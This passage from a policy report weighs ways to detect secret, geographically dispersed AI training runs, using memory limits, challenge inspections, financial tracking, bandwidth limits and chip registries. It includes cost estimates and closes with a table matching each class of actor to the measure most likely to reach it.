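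MIRI wrote in April 2026 that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In a paper the following month, Rahman estimated that it would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50 per cent, from $31 million to about $46 million. The two estimates probably describe runs of different sizes. MIRI didn't specify the total training compute but mentioned tens of thousands of sites, whereas Rahman's cheapest 10^25 FLOP run under the original limit uses 34.

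Size may not explain the whole difference. The paper's cheapest runs at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sites with 16 H100s, so the memory limit would not affect them. Rahman's change to the simulator's compression setting may also have contributed, but neither source says so. The 50 per cent figure is safer to use because it refers to a stated amount of training.

The memory limit's effectiveness also depends on slow connections. Rahman's cheapest runs at 300 megabits per second ($18.6 million) and 1 gigabit per second ($12.9 million) both use 16-H100 sites that comply with the limit. The $12.9 million run would produce a model only slightly worse than the original $31 million run, equivalent to using 5.7 × 10^24 rather than 6.4 × 10^24 operations at a single site. Rahman accepts that a faster connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips. MIRI's claim that the memory limit "closes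 the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong, at least where fast connections are easy to get.

The limit would still make some existing chips less useful to an evader, and it would burden few honest owners. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the permitted amount. But no government has adopted a memory limit, and an authority would need a way to find clusters that exceeded it.

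### Inspections need a lead

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a place where inspectors suspect a violation. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's facilities up to 18 times a year each, and the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Rahman incorrectly states that the two countries inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The treaty shows that rival powers can agree to let inspectors into sensitive sites, but no such arrangement exists for AI training.

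Having more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose that 34 secret sites are hidden among 10,000 buildings that might contain AI chips, and that inspectors visit 100 of these at random each year. Over two years, their chance of finding at least one site is

1 − (1 − 34 / 10,000)^200 ≈ 49 per cent

If there were one secret site, the chance of finding it would be 2 per cent. But a site with 16 chips fits into an ordinary commercial building. With a million possible buildings, the chance of finding at least one of the 34 sites falls to 0.7 per cent. Inspectors therefore need a tip, a suspicious purchase or a gap in the chip registry to know where to look.

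Because a run can survive losing a site, Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. If inspectors find only one site, the owner's records or software might link it to the others, but MIRI expects a careful operator to make those links hard to trace.

### Following the money

Investigators could look for buyers who split up purchases of chips, power equipment and server space to escape notice, as banks look for customers who split up payments. They could also audit companies they suspect of hiding such purchases. This should work best against startups and large firms, which keep accounts and answer to investors or shareholders.

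Smuggling cases cast doubt on Rahman's view that large private chip purchases are easy to detect. Senator Mike Rounds's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

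These cases show that investigators can uncover large purchases, but a great deal of hardware may change hands first. The dispersed run at 10^25 FLOP would cost less than a third as much as one of those $100 million deals, and the run at 10^24 FLOP less than a fiftieth. Smugglers can sell the chips and disappear, while a secret developer has to keep them running for months. An investigation that takes a year would therefore be too late to stop many smugglers but could still catch a two-year training run.

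Financial intelligence is weaker against a state, which can pay for a programme from a secret budget and order its own banks not to report the payments. If the state has to buy its chips abroad, foreign investigators may still notice the purchases.

### Watching or slowing the connections

Internet providers cannot read most of the traffic they carry because it is encrypted, but they can see how much data each customer sends and where it goes. Rahman estimates that a site in the 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second, compared with average American speeds of 310 for downloads and 57 for uploads.

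That comparison slightly understates what a provider could notice, because few households use their full connection all day. A steady 40 megabits per second adds up to about 13 terabytes a month. That much traffic might stand out on a residential street, but would hardly be noticeable at a business that runs backups or handles video. Rahman's rating of "very low" seems reasonable for a search that starts with traffic alone. Traffic records could be more useful once investigators had a suspect and wanted to find the other sites.

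Capping connection speeds would hurt the evader more. A cap of 30 megabits per second would nearly quadruple the hardware cost at 10^25 FLOP, while at the average Chinese connection speed the run would cost $34 million, barely more than in the main scenario. But a government would have to impose the cap on millions of ordinary customers, because it would not know which of them had the chips.

Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips inside declared data centres is much more practical. A company that claims to be answering customers' queries needs little data to pass between these groups, whereas ordinary training needs a great deal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Finished models generating text, images or video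 sent less than 1 megabyte per second, apart from a burst when the model loaded. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time without interfering much with customers' queries.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with updates every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They concluded that the bandwidth limit still worked, but their version did not use the heavy compression that helped to train Covenant-72B. With that compression, an update for the 8-billion-parameter model in their test would be about 0.2 gigabytes, which a machine could send in under four minutes at the limit. The mechanism should be tested against such methods before a treaty relies on it. It also works only if inspectors can trust the measurements and know about every link between the machines.

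### Can governments still govern computing?

Critics of compute governance doubt that any of these measures can last. Developers can stay just under a published limit, as Hyperdimensional's essay objected, and better training methods make this easier every year. Ansari notes that a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, because the computation used in frontier training has doubled about every six months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold, which would reduce the burden on developers of ordinary models but exempt some models that may be dangerous.

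Another objection is that controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares chip tracking with the strict American satellite export rules of 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The article is mainly about American competitiveness, but if buyers switch to suppliers that do not track their chips, a registry will cover less of the world's computing power. Supporters of controls can answer that China would try to build its own chip industry anyway.

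In response to the broader criticism, Kryś and colleagues say that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need. Companies with large stocks of chips can adopt the same methods and will probably stay ahead. The most advanced chips contain very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half their cost, so they remain expensive and hard to replace. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest extending them to networking equipment and memory speed.

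A chip registry can work against the largest runs, because an actor that wants 75,000 chips has to get them from a small number of manufacturers, whether it puts them in one building or thousands. It works poorly at the treaty draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, where 32 H100s are enough, because a registry of 20 million chips is unlikely to be accurate enough to find 32 missing ones. Critics are also right that a rule is easy to evade if it relies on a single building or on the total a developer reports.

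Timing may be the hardest problem. Secure meters would take about five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely, and Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Once more countries can make advanced chips, one group of governments will find it harder to require meters in all of those chips.

### Which measure reaches which actor

Reporting rules are unlikely to deter an organised criminal group, a secret state programme or a wealthy individual who has already decided to break a ban. The group and the individual would incriminate themselves by reporting. A state programme answers to its own government, and foreign regulators have little power over it. Anonymous contributors to a collective also have little to fear from a reporting rule, but the collective's named organiser does have reason to fear one.

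The table lists the measure most likely to reach each of the seven actor classes and that measure's main weakness. It also includes cloud companies' checks on their customers, because these are often the only measure that reaches someone who rents chips.

| Actor class | Does a reporting rule deter it? | Measure most likely to reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (OC1 and OC2) | Seldom relevant, since they can't afford a run above the main thresholds | Cloud companies' checks on customers | Cheap fine-tuning of published models |
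| Organised groups (OC3) | No | Fixed rewards for informers; cloud checks | A few dozen chips fit in one room |
| Startups and wealthy individuals | Most startups, yes; an individual determined to break a ban, no | Financial records and cloud checks | Investigators need a reason to look |
| Open training collectives | The organiser, yes; anonymous contributors, no | Legal duties on the organiser | Others can continue from the published code and weights |
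| Large AI firms | Yes | Chip registry, with limits on the links inside declared data centres | The firm may lie about what its chips are doing |
| Ordinary state programmes (OC4) | No | Tracking of imported chips; foreign intelligence | A programme may need only a few hundred chips |
| Top-priority state programmes (OC5) | No | Foreign intelligence, followed by challenge inspections | The state may make its own chips and refuse entry |
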